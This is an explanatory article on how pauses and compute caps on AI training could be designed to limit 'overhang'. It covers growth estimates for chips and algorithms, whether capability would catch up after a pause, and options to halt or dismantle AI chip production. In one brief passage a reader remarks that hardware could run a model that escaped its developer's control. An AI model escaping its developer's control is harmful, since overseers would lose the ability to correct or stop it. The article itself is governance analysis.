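# How pauses and compute caps on AI could be designed to limit overhang

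## What is overhang, and how would a pause in AI training create it?

Overhang is the gap between the AI capability that rules allow and the capability that existing chips and known algorithms would permit. A pause on AI is a rule that stops the training of more powerful AI systems for a time. Supporters hope to use that time for safety research and for writing laws. A common objection is that a pause stops only the training, while factories keep producing chips, researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train, and money keeps accumulating. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these at once, and AI capability may rise within months by an amount that would otherwise have taken years.

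Such a jump could be worse than the same progress spread over the same years. Safety researchers would have less time with the most advanced models, and the public would have less time to get used to one level of capability before the next arrived. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, described this worry in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and added that if catch-up growth were certain, it might be better not to pause at all. Researchers disagree about whether capability jumps after an interruption. Supporters of a pause have proposed designs to keep the gap small.

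### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Developers train it on specialised chips, which repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts its training data well. Training also takes algorithms (the design of the network and the method for training it), data, money and researchers.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders have little data on the newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place. FLOPS means operations per second and describes the speed of hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues,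 2025) distinguishes the two terms because rules may refer to either.

Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

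More compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers measure the improvement by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fits the usual curve to small language models, in which the loss equals a floor that no amount of training can remove plus a remainder that shrinks as a power of the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the remainder by roughly the same proportion.

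Better algorithms reach the same loss with fewer FLOP. If a new method needs a third of the computation, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method does the work of 3 × 10^26 with the old one. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. "Algorithms" is used loosely here, because efficiency also includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) counts these gains and argues that much of the measured improvement may come from cleaner, better-chosen and machine-written data.

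The inputs then reduce to two quantities, chips and efficiency. Money counts toward chips because it buys or rents them, and research counts toward efficiency because researchers find better methods and data.

### Pauses, caps and pacing

A pause stops frontier training or capability research for a time. Most proposals use the amount of computation to decide which training runs count as frontier. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training runs above a set number of FLOP.

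A training cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that one run may use. Under a cap set at the size of today's largest run, developers may still train new models with better methods, so models will keep improving, as they would not in a full pause. Pacing means slowing frontier development to a chosen speed without stopping it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) suggests an early version, in which leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Several 2026 proposals take up the idea.

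Compute overhang, also called hardware overhang, is the part of overhang that comes from existing chips that developers are not allowed to use for larger training runs. Algorithmic overhang is the part that comes from better training methods that researchers know about but have not yet applied at scale. A full stop on training builds up both, while a cap mostly builds up compute overhang because developers can still apply new methods in the runs it allows.

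*Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) treats overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them. One reader of the post took the word to be mainly about running models, reasoning that GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about 8 to run, so there would be plenty of hardware to run a model that escaped its developer's control. That is a real concern, but it is separate from how quickly developers could raise capabilities.

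### How large the gap gets

Let H be the usable chip capacity and A the efficiency of the best known algorithms. Then, in units of effective compute,

possible capability = H × A

overhang = (H × A) ÷ permitted capability

In a simple example, a worldwide rule stops all frontier training but lets chip factories and researchers keep working. The number of AI chips in existence doubles every year, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Each quantity is set to 1 on the day the rule begins.

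| Years into the stop | H | A | Possible capability (H × A) | Permitted capability | Overhang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 216 | 1 | 216 |

After three years, compute overhang is a factor of 8 and algorithmic overhang is a factor of 27. These multiply, so the total gap is a factor of 216.

A 216-fold gap in effective compute equals about two years of growth at recent rates. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026. Algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The gap is less than three years' worth of growth because developers have been enlarging their training runs faster than the chip stock grows in the example, partly by spending more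 and training for longer. A 216-fold gap does not make an AI 216 times as clever, since the loss falls slowly as compute multiplies.

If a fixed cap at the day-one size replaces the full stop, developers apply the 27-fold better algorithms within the cap. Permitted capability rises to 27, and the overhang is 216 ÷ 27 = 8. The cap creates much less overhang than the full stop, but it also restrains capability much less.

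Starting H at 1 leaves out the gap that already exists between the compute developers have and the compute they could get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half. With or without a pause, a developer with enough money could outbid other users for more of the rest. H therefore has to measure usable capacity, meaning the compute a developer could actually gather for one training run, which can grow faster or slower than the world's chip stock.

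The rates in the example are illustrative. Measured growth in chips is somewhat faster than doubling every year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the computing power of chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 data note on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3-fold a year, taken from an earlier study of language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3-fold, by tracking what it costs to run openly available models at a given benchmark score and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might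 Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests the highest rate, based on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. These estimates rest on few data points, and the newsletter's author concedes that one of his earlier figures may have been as much as nine times too fast.

Any single figure for the overhang from a future pause is mostly a guess about algorithmic progress, because uncertainty about that rate compounds each year. With chips at 2.6-fold a year and algorithms at 10-fold, the gap after a three-year full stop is about 17,600-fold. It is about 140-fold at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress and about 2.2 million-fold at the top.

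Multiplying H by A is also a problem because A seems to depend on H. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer is a scale-dependent algorithm, meaning that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. They estimate that the move to transformers and a later correction in how developers balance model size against data account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested helped a little, and by about the same factor at every size.

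If that is right, some of the gains that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from ever larger training runs, and efficiency might grow more slowly during a pause than the yearly rates suggest. Efficiency could also jump unexpectedly when the pause ends, because a method that looks unremarkable in small experiments might help far more in the first large run. The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. H × A is a reasonable way to account for overhang, as long as its output isn't treated as a forecast.

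### Where the objection comes from

The argument became prominent in February 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason, as quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, was that an early arrival made "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely. If AGI comes while chips are scarce, further improvement has to wait for more chips. If it comes ten years later, one reader explained, it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

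Other readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that developers in 2023 could have bought far more compute than they did, so an early AGI would arrive with a large overhang anyway. Another asked why someone who worried about spare chips was raising money to make more of them.

Altman's argument against waiting was easily turned into an argument against a pause. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). The letter quoted a sentence about limiting the growth of compute from the same OpenAI essay that contained Altman's argument, and replied that the time to do so had come.

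In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called hardware overhang a reasonable objection to the letter and worth considering for longer pauses, but he thought six months was too short for it to matter. He expected developers to keep collecting data and refining their techniques, so the next model would come out six months later and be nearly six months better, which is overhang on a small scale. At the illustrative rates, a full six-month pause would leave a gap of about 2.4-fold. The five-year ban that AI Impacts used as its example later that year would leave a 32-fold gap from chips alone, and a 7,776-fold gap with algorithms included.

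### Where a design can act

The formula offers three places to intervene, H, A and the permitted level, and the way the rule ends is a fourth.

A design can hold down H by stopping chip production, or by monitoring or retiring existing chips. Freezing the chip stock from the first day would reduce the three-year gap in the example from 216 to 27. A design can also hold down A by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Without the chip freeze, this restriction would leave a gap of 8 if it worked perfectly.

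The permitted level can rise while the rule is in force, as it does under pacing. If it doubled every year, the three-year gap would be 27 instead of 216, but the world would have to live with increasingly capable AI in the meantime. Under a fixed compute cap, the permitted level can rise without anyone deciding that it should, because algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold for this reason. But lowering the cap to cancel out better algorithms adds the gains from those algorithms back into the gap.

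*Cruxes for overhang* argues that if a limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it is irrelevant. The danger is that the limit could disappear suddenly, which the post says could happen if an expiry date passes, a court strikes the limit down, or a government repeals it after a rival's breakthrough. The post recommends that anyone writing a limit decide beforehand what comes after it, preferably by having the limit rise gradually or by replacing it with safety audits of training runs.

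## Does capability really jump when a pause ends?

The size of the overhang limits how far capability could rise after a pause. How fast developers would close the gap is a separate question, and the designs for limiting overhang matter most if the gap would close very fast.

### Resuming or catching up

In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts compares two simple models of a developer that pauses larger training runs and later resumes them. In one model, progress resumes at the old rate, so a one-year pause leaves the developer permanently a year behind where it would have been. In the other, the developer catches up to where it would have been without the pause.

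Effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a year after a one-year pause ends, it would be 15 times its pre-pause level under the resuming model and 225 times under the catch-up model. Only the catch-up model predicts a jump. The difference also matters to a leading company considering pausing alone, because it would permanently lose its lead if progress merely resumed.

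Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle but says he doesn't know where. He suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have been. He also asks whether a developer could carry out a run of 10^28 FLOP now, which is still about 20 times the largest known run. Catch-up is realistic if money quickly buys compute and compute alone determines capability, but not if compute far beyond past runs would mostly go to waste.

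He gives two reasons to doubt a full catch-up. First, developers learn from each training run, so a 10^28 FLOP run would go better for a team that had done a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Second, AI progress leads to more progress, because better models speed up research, bring in revenue and attract investors and staff. A pause interrupts both processes, though developers could still use their existing models to help with research when it ended.

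### What happened to other technologies

Historical evidence would have to come from a technology whose development stopped for outside reasons while its inputs kept improving. Jeffrey Heninger, also at AI Impacts, looked for one in 2023. He went through 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and 135 entries in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. He searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then a rapid return to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and better inputs had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

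The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers set no new records between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work but also led engineers to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Record speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

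The graph for optical cables looked more like overhang, but the delay came from the technology itself. Engineers usually needed one major change to reach the next generation of cable, and the fourth generation needed three at once. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, seemed promising as a case because general industrial methods improved while alcohol was illegal. But Heninger found no usable cost data, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

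Heninger also points to nuclear power, whose costs were falling in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope for costs about ten times lower. Extending the 1960s trend to the present would make costs a million times lower, so even these advocates don't expect full catch-up. He concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

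The search is weaker evidence than its 156 datasets suggest. Most of these technologies never went through a pause imposed from outside, so they can't show what follows one. Naval building after the arms treaties of the 1920s and 1930s is another possible case, but the tonnage data are unreliable. In the one good match, progress did speed up. Heninger notes that fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers had good reason to keep improving the engines while record attempts were stopped.

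That is also why AI may differ from the other technologies he examined. A commenter on the AI Impacts post argued that research into the technology itself limits progress in most technologies, while the limit for AI may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier training stops. The early web spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Nobody had paused the web, so this example supports only the second half of the overhang argument, that growth can be fast once the inputs are in place.

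### Would chips keep improving during a pause?

The commenter's argument fails if a pause also slows the chip industry, and *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 post on the LessWrong forum, argues that it would. The post divides the inputs to frontier AI into chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes software for large training runs and teams of very skilled people working in one place. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for all three. Chip companies would spend less on research and build fewer factories, investors would put less into AI, and fewer people would enter the field.

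The author writes that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the rest continued at full speed. If several inputs are behind schedule, developers who solve one shortage run into the next. Some of the work also has to happen in order, and may take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

Heninger adds that a ban would signal to investors that AI is not the next big thing. Venture capital might return quickly afterwards, but researchers who had changed careers would be harder to win back. Losing their knowledge could matter a great deal, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that differences between developers' private methods change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. A company that had plenty of chips but had lost its best team might catch up slowly.

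The LessWrong author also argues that safety researchers would lose much time with the most advanced models only if the jump were fast. If the stage just short of dangerous AI would last about two years without a pause, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The author doubts they could do it that quickly.

Progress without a pause might not be gradual either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of AI. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might discover algorithms that needed far less. And once a large training run finishes, its chips are free to run many copies of the new model.

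Readers of the LessWrong post replied that Nvidia also sells chips to gamers, and that companies would want more chips to run existing models even if nobody trained new ones. One reader estimated the gap after a three-year pause at about 32,000-fold, multiplying 64 times more compute per dollar, 64 times better algorithms and budgets eight times as large. The author answered that chipmakers plan around expected demand, and that the leading developers would not keep raising their budgets smoothly through a long pause.

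The readers' reply is stronger now that serving customers has become a huge business. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a projection that inference (running finished models) would take 65% of all AI compute in 2026. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small fraction of what developers spend on compute for research and development, with a median estimate of about 12% for the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models. If both figures held across the industry, final training runs would use about 12% of the remaining 35%, or about 4% of all AI compute, so a cap on their size would barely affect chip orders.

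A ban on all capability research would affect far more AI compute, perhaps a third of the total. Developers could use the freed chips to serve customers, and would need no new ones until customer demand had absorbed them. If demand grew 2.6-fold a year, as compute capacity has been doing, it would absorb the freed chips in only about five months.

But demand might not keep growing like that. Customers buy more partly because models improve, and investors pay for data centres partly because they expect stronger models. Developers are also getting better at serving customers with the chips they have. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than compute capacity. During a long pause, such gains could replace many chip purchases. The reply is therefore strong against the idea that a training cap or a short pause would starve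 the chip industry, but weaker for a full stop that everyone expects to last for years.

### Would scarce compute produce better algorithms?

A pause or cap might also make algorithms improve faster. One reader of *Cruxes for overhang* argued that researchers who expect twice as much compute next year look for different methods from researchers who expect no increase. The second group might find much more efficient methods, some of which would also work in large runs. Lifting the limit would then let developers combine the new methods with all the chips they had been unable to use.

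Stein-Perlman doubts this. He argues that staff who work on enlarging training runs can't easily switch to inventing better algorithms, and that developers have enough money to pursue both. They should already be taking any easy gains in efficiency. Some improvements also depend on scale. He holds this view tentatively and says that people at major developers could change his mind.

US export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, offer a partial test. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, sorted AI papers by the terms in their titles and abstracts and compared Chinese output with American. After the controls began, Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to compressing models and to fine-tuning and running them efficiently. The comparison doesn't establish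 that the controls caused this shift, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing fast in the same years. Most of these topics concern adapting or running a finished model, so progress on them would do little for a large training run after a pause.

Researchers can make progress with few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in the openly available models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them. He also thinks strict caps could push researchers towards methods that need less compute to develop and mainly help smaller systems. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances need little compute, but that the most significant ones often depend on having more. A shortage of chips probably changes what researchers work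 on more than it speeds them up, although nobody has tested how well the resulting methods would work in a frontier-sized training run.

### How much of the lost time comes back

The two models in *Cruxes for overhang* are extremes, and the rate of chip growth during a pause helps to decide where the outcome falls between them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides equations for this. In the numerical scenario,

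speed of progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

In the scenario, research productivity rises with capability because better models help with research, and compute doubles every six months whether or not developers pause. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan gets from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

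Suppose developers stop all capability research for the first 12 months. Their compute quadruples in that time, so when they restart, research goes twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause. The table shows the result and two variations in which chip growth slows or stops during the pause, then returns to its usual rate.

| Compute during the 12-month pause | Months from restart to the final milestone | Months later than with no pause |
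| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 6 months | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Does not grow | 18 | 12 |

The last row matches the resuming model exactly. In the first row, developers win back almost seven of the 12 months, but gradually, over most of a year. The measured growth of 2.6-fold a year falls between the first two rows. All three rows assume that nobody improves algorithms during the pause. If algorithmic research continued, developers would win back more time.

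The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country could catch up by secretly breaking it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause while their compute keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen capability level. Two years in, it would need only 5.74 months.

Catching up quickly doesn't always raise the danger in Gan's scenario. Part of the risk accumulates each month a dangerous model is in use, so developers who pass through the later stages faster face it for less time. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. This result depends on the assumption that the risk of advancing to a stronger model grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster, a rapid catch-up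 could increase the danger, as people who worry about overhang expect.

The design of the rule partly determines the size of the jump, because it determines which inputs keep growing. A cap on the largest training runs barely affects chip orders, research teams or revenue, so developers could use their spare chips soon after it ended. A long stop on all capability research would weaken all three, though customer demand might still sustain chip production. If chip production stopped too, developers would have much less unused computing power to draw on afterward.

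## Should the production of AI chips stop along with training?

Stopping chip production on the first day of the pause would cut the gap in the three-year example from 216-fold to 27-fold, all of it from algorithmic progress. At recent rates, a 216-fold gap equals about two years of growth and a 27-fold gap about 15 months, so the freeze would shorten the possible catch-up by about nine months. If chips grew at the measured 2.6-fold a year, the gap without a freeze would be about 475-fold, and the freeze would shorten the possible catch-up by a little over a year.

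Customers would keep ordering chips during a pause on training, so governments would have to stop production directly. They could do so at several points in the supply chain because it is narrow.

### Who makes AI chips

Chip production depends on lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers to mark out the circuits. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. According to Low, Turner and Dean's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), each machine has more than 100,000 components and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, which probably no other company could supply. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, says in *Building the Pause Button* that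 the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

Chip factories, known as fabs, use these machines to make logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The industry labels each process generation in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC has reached 2 nm, while Chinese fabs are at 7 nm.

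An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives their rounded shares of HBM revenue as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does most of this packaging with a method it calls CoWoS, and outsources some to firms such as ASE and Amkor.

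HBM and CoWoS are used almost exclusively for AI, while advanced logic is not. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four leading US designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. They took roughly 80 to 85% of CoWoS capacity and, by late 2025, nearly all HBM. Closing the fabs to stop AI chips would therefore also stop a much larger output of processors for phones, computers and network equipment. Stopping HBM and CoWoS would not affect most of that output.

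US export controls offer some evidence that governments can restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US rules effectively closed that market. That month's shipments also suggest how much buyers could stockpile between the announcement of a halt and the day it takes effect.

### The Chip Production Moratorium

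*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, called the Chip Production Moratorium. Barnett and his coauthors reason that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. When they wrote, forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. AI progress seemed likely to depend on that growth, which depended on a few dozen advanced fabs.

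The moratorium is easier to check than a limit on training. Inspectors enforcing a training cap have to find out what thousands of working chips are calculating, while the moratorium only requires rival countries to confirm that nobody is producing cutting-edge chips. Fabs are large and expensive, and satellite images and electricity use can show whether one has shut down. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdles to verifying a shutdown or to spotting new fabs under construction. They rate inspections of working fabs one step lower because these would take significant effort to implement.

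That lower rating matters if the halt is meant to exempt phone processors. It is easy to see that a fab has closed, but inspectors would have to check that a fab still making phone processors makes nothing else. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. They cite a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that let inspectors monitor former missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh the vehicles that left, and sometimes X-ray them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to judge from the outside than missiles. A ban would also give designers a reason to make AI chips that look like something else.

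Barnett and colleagues describe controls on existing chips and on algorithmic research as helpful additions that "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". They don't calculate the delay, which depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve without new hardware. Suppose dangerous AI needs 100 times the effective compute that the frozen chip stock supplies today. Developers would reach that level in about four years if algorithms improved 3-fold a year, or in two years at Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year.

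A delay of decades requires algorithmic progress to slow drastically. That might happen, since Gundlach and colleagues tie 88% of past efficiency gains to larger training runs. If only the other 12% of a 3-fold yearly gain continued, algorithms would improve by about 14% a year and the 100-fold gap would take 35 years to close. But this calculation extrapolates far from the results of small experiments.

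The premise has also weakened since the paper appeared in mid-2025. If recent growth rates have held, AI computing capacity has grown roughly fourfold since then. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it.

### Milder and harsher versions

Governments could also restrict production without stopping it, or go further and remove the means of production. The table applies the three-year example to each version, assuming that better chips account for half the yearly growth in H on a logarithmic scale and that a quota would let the chip stock grow by 10% a year.

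| Measure | H after three years | Overhang | Effect on ordinary electronics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on chips | 8 | 216 | None |
| Only chips with built-in controls | 8 | 216 | None |
| Freeze on new chip generations | 2.8 | 76 | Slower improvement if the freeze covers manufacturing processes |
| Production quota | 1.3 | 36 | Little |
| Halt to AI chip production | 1 | 27 | Little if the halt acts on HBM and packaging |
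| Dismantling fabs and lithography machines | 1 | 27 | Large for products that use advanced chips |

If AI chip production had stopped at the end of 2025, working capacity would still have risen by roughly 25 to 67% once owners installed all the chips they had bought but were not yet running. Over a longer halt, capacity would fall because AI chips typically last only a few years.

**Built-in controls** could make a chip report its location or stop working without a valid licence. Barnett and colleagues give the technology for verifying such controls their lowest rating, meaning it lacks even working prototypes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state that fears getting caught. Even perfect controls wouldn't reduce the overhang at the lawful end of a pause, when every chip would become usable. They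 would help if a country broke the rules, because inspectors could disable its chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes **a freeze on chip generations**. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of manufacturing them. Fabs could still make existing chips. A ban on better AI chip designs would not affect phones, but a ban on better manufacturing processes could hold back both phone and AI processors because they are made with the same processes.

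An older forum post, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, proposes restricting only processors that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. The post compares these chips to enriched uranium, which is much harder to produce than bomb physics is to learn. This would spare the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers but affect graphics chips for video games.

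Article VI of the draft treaty lets fabs continue making AI chips only if inspectors can track each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. The treaty's governing council may also limit yearly output to replacements for ageing chips and modest growth. Member countries could freely trade phone and computer chips with each other, but sales to other countries would need approval.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who described the moratorium, also helped write this milder treaty. Scher and colleagues would let countries make and use new chips because they consider tracking feasible and don't want to lose the chips' benefits. They also expect this permission to give countries a reason to join. They keep a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case tracking chips and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

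**A full halt to AI chips** could make some electronics cheaper. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) reports that AI's demand for memory has raised laptop and smartphone prices and may raise car prices next. Samsung's chief financial officer expects the memory shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028. If production of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips stopped, memory companies could presumably turn some of that capacity back to ordinary memory. A halt that closed fabs would instead raise prices.

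**Dismantling** is the most drastic version. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger proposed it in April 2026 in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international agreement that let countries check on each other. They would compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to watch the industry's former workers to make sure nobody rebuilt it in secret.

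Krueger presents this as a way to avoid mass surveillance. He fears that if dangerous AI becomes ever cheaper to build, governments will either slowly tighten control over everyone who owns a computer or react in a panic after a disaster, perhaps by bombing data centres. Removing the hardware early would require governments to watch far fewer people.

He argues that consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much in the past decade. A reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely and pointed out that he also mentions closing mines, which would affect anything that uses high-quality silicon. The post doesn't answer the question.

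Krueger's view has some support if governments remove only EUV machines. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, before chipmakers started using EUV machines commercially in 2019. Phones would therefore go back to roughly 2018 technology. Cars would lose less, since most of their chips come from older processes.

But AI chips wouldn't disappear. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can make 7 nm chips by printing a layer in several passes. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and Huawei is trying to push the method further, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). To prevent production on the scale that GPT-4 needed, governments would have to remove DUV machines as well, and that would harm ordinary electronics far more than Krueger suggests.

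### What a halt would cost

The four US designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion a year earlier. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have become the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms. A halt would cut their income and prevent any work the missing chips could have done, including work unrelated to developing stronger AI.

Proponents answer that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which they consider unacceptable whatever the economic benefits. This answer won't persuade a government that thinks the risk is tiny, and it supports a halt for reasons other than overhang. If the only aim were to shorten the catch-up after a three-year pause by nine months or a year, closing one of the world's most valuable industries would be a very expensive way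 to do it. The stronger case for a halt is that it limits what anyone can build during the pause, including people who break the rules.

The costs would also fall unevenly. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose a large part of an industry to restrain AI developers who are mostly in the United States and China. Taiwan may also see its fabs as a reason for other countries to defend it. Krueger considers the geography an advantage, because the most important companies are in the United States or allied countries, whose governments could close them. The buyouts he proposes would compensate the owners but wouldn't replace the fabs' strategic value to Taiwan. Taiwan could more easily accept a halt to AI chips alone, since TSMC could continue making other processors. TSMC would still lose much of its packaging business, which it says has been growing by 80% a year, as reported on Webull.

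Companies would fight a halt to chip production. In 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that wasn't among the most advanced. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president to drop the ban and succeeded, according to Phenomenal World (2025). A production halt would threaten far more income. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as concern grows, and expect leaders to act once they understand the danger.

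Even if lobbying ended a halt in chip production early, the halt would still have reduced the overhang, because developers would have fewer chips to use when it ended. Rules that only limit how people use chips, such as a training cap, lack this advantage. A government can repeal a training cap in a day, and developers could then use every chip that companies built while it was in force.

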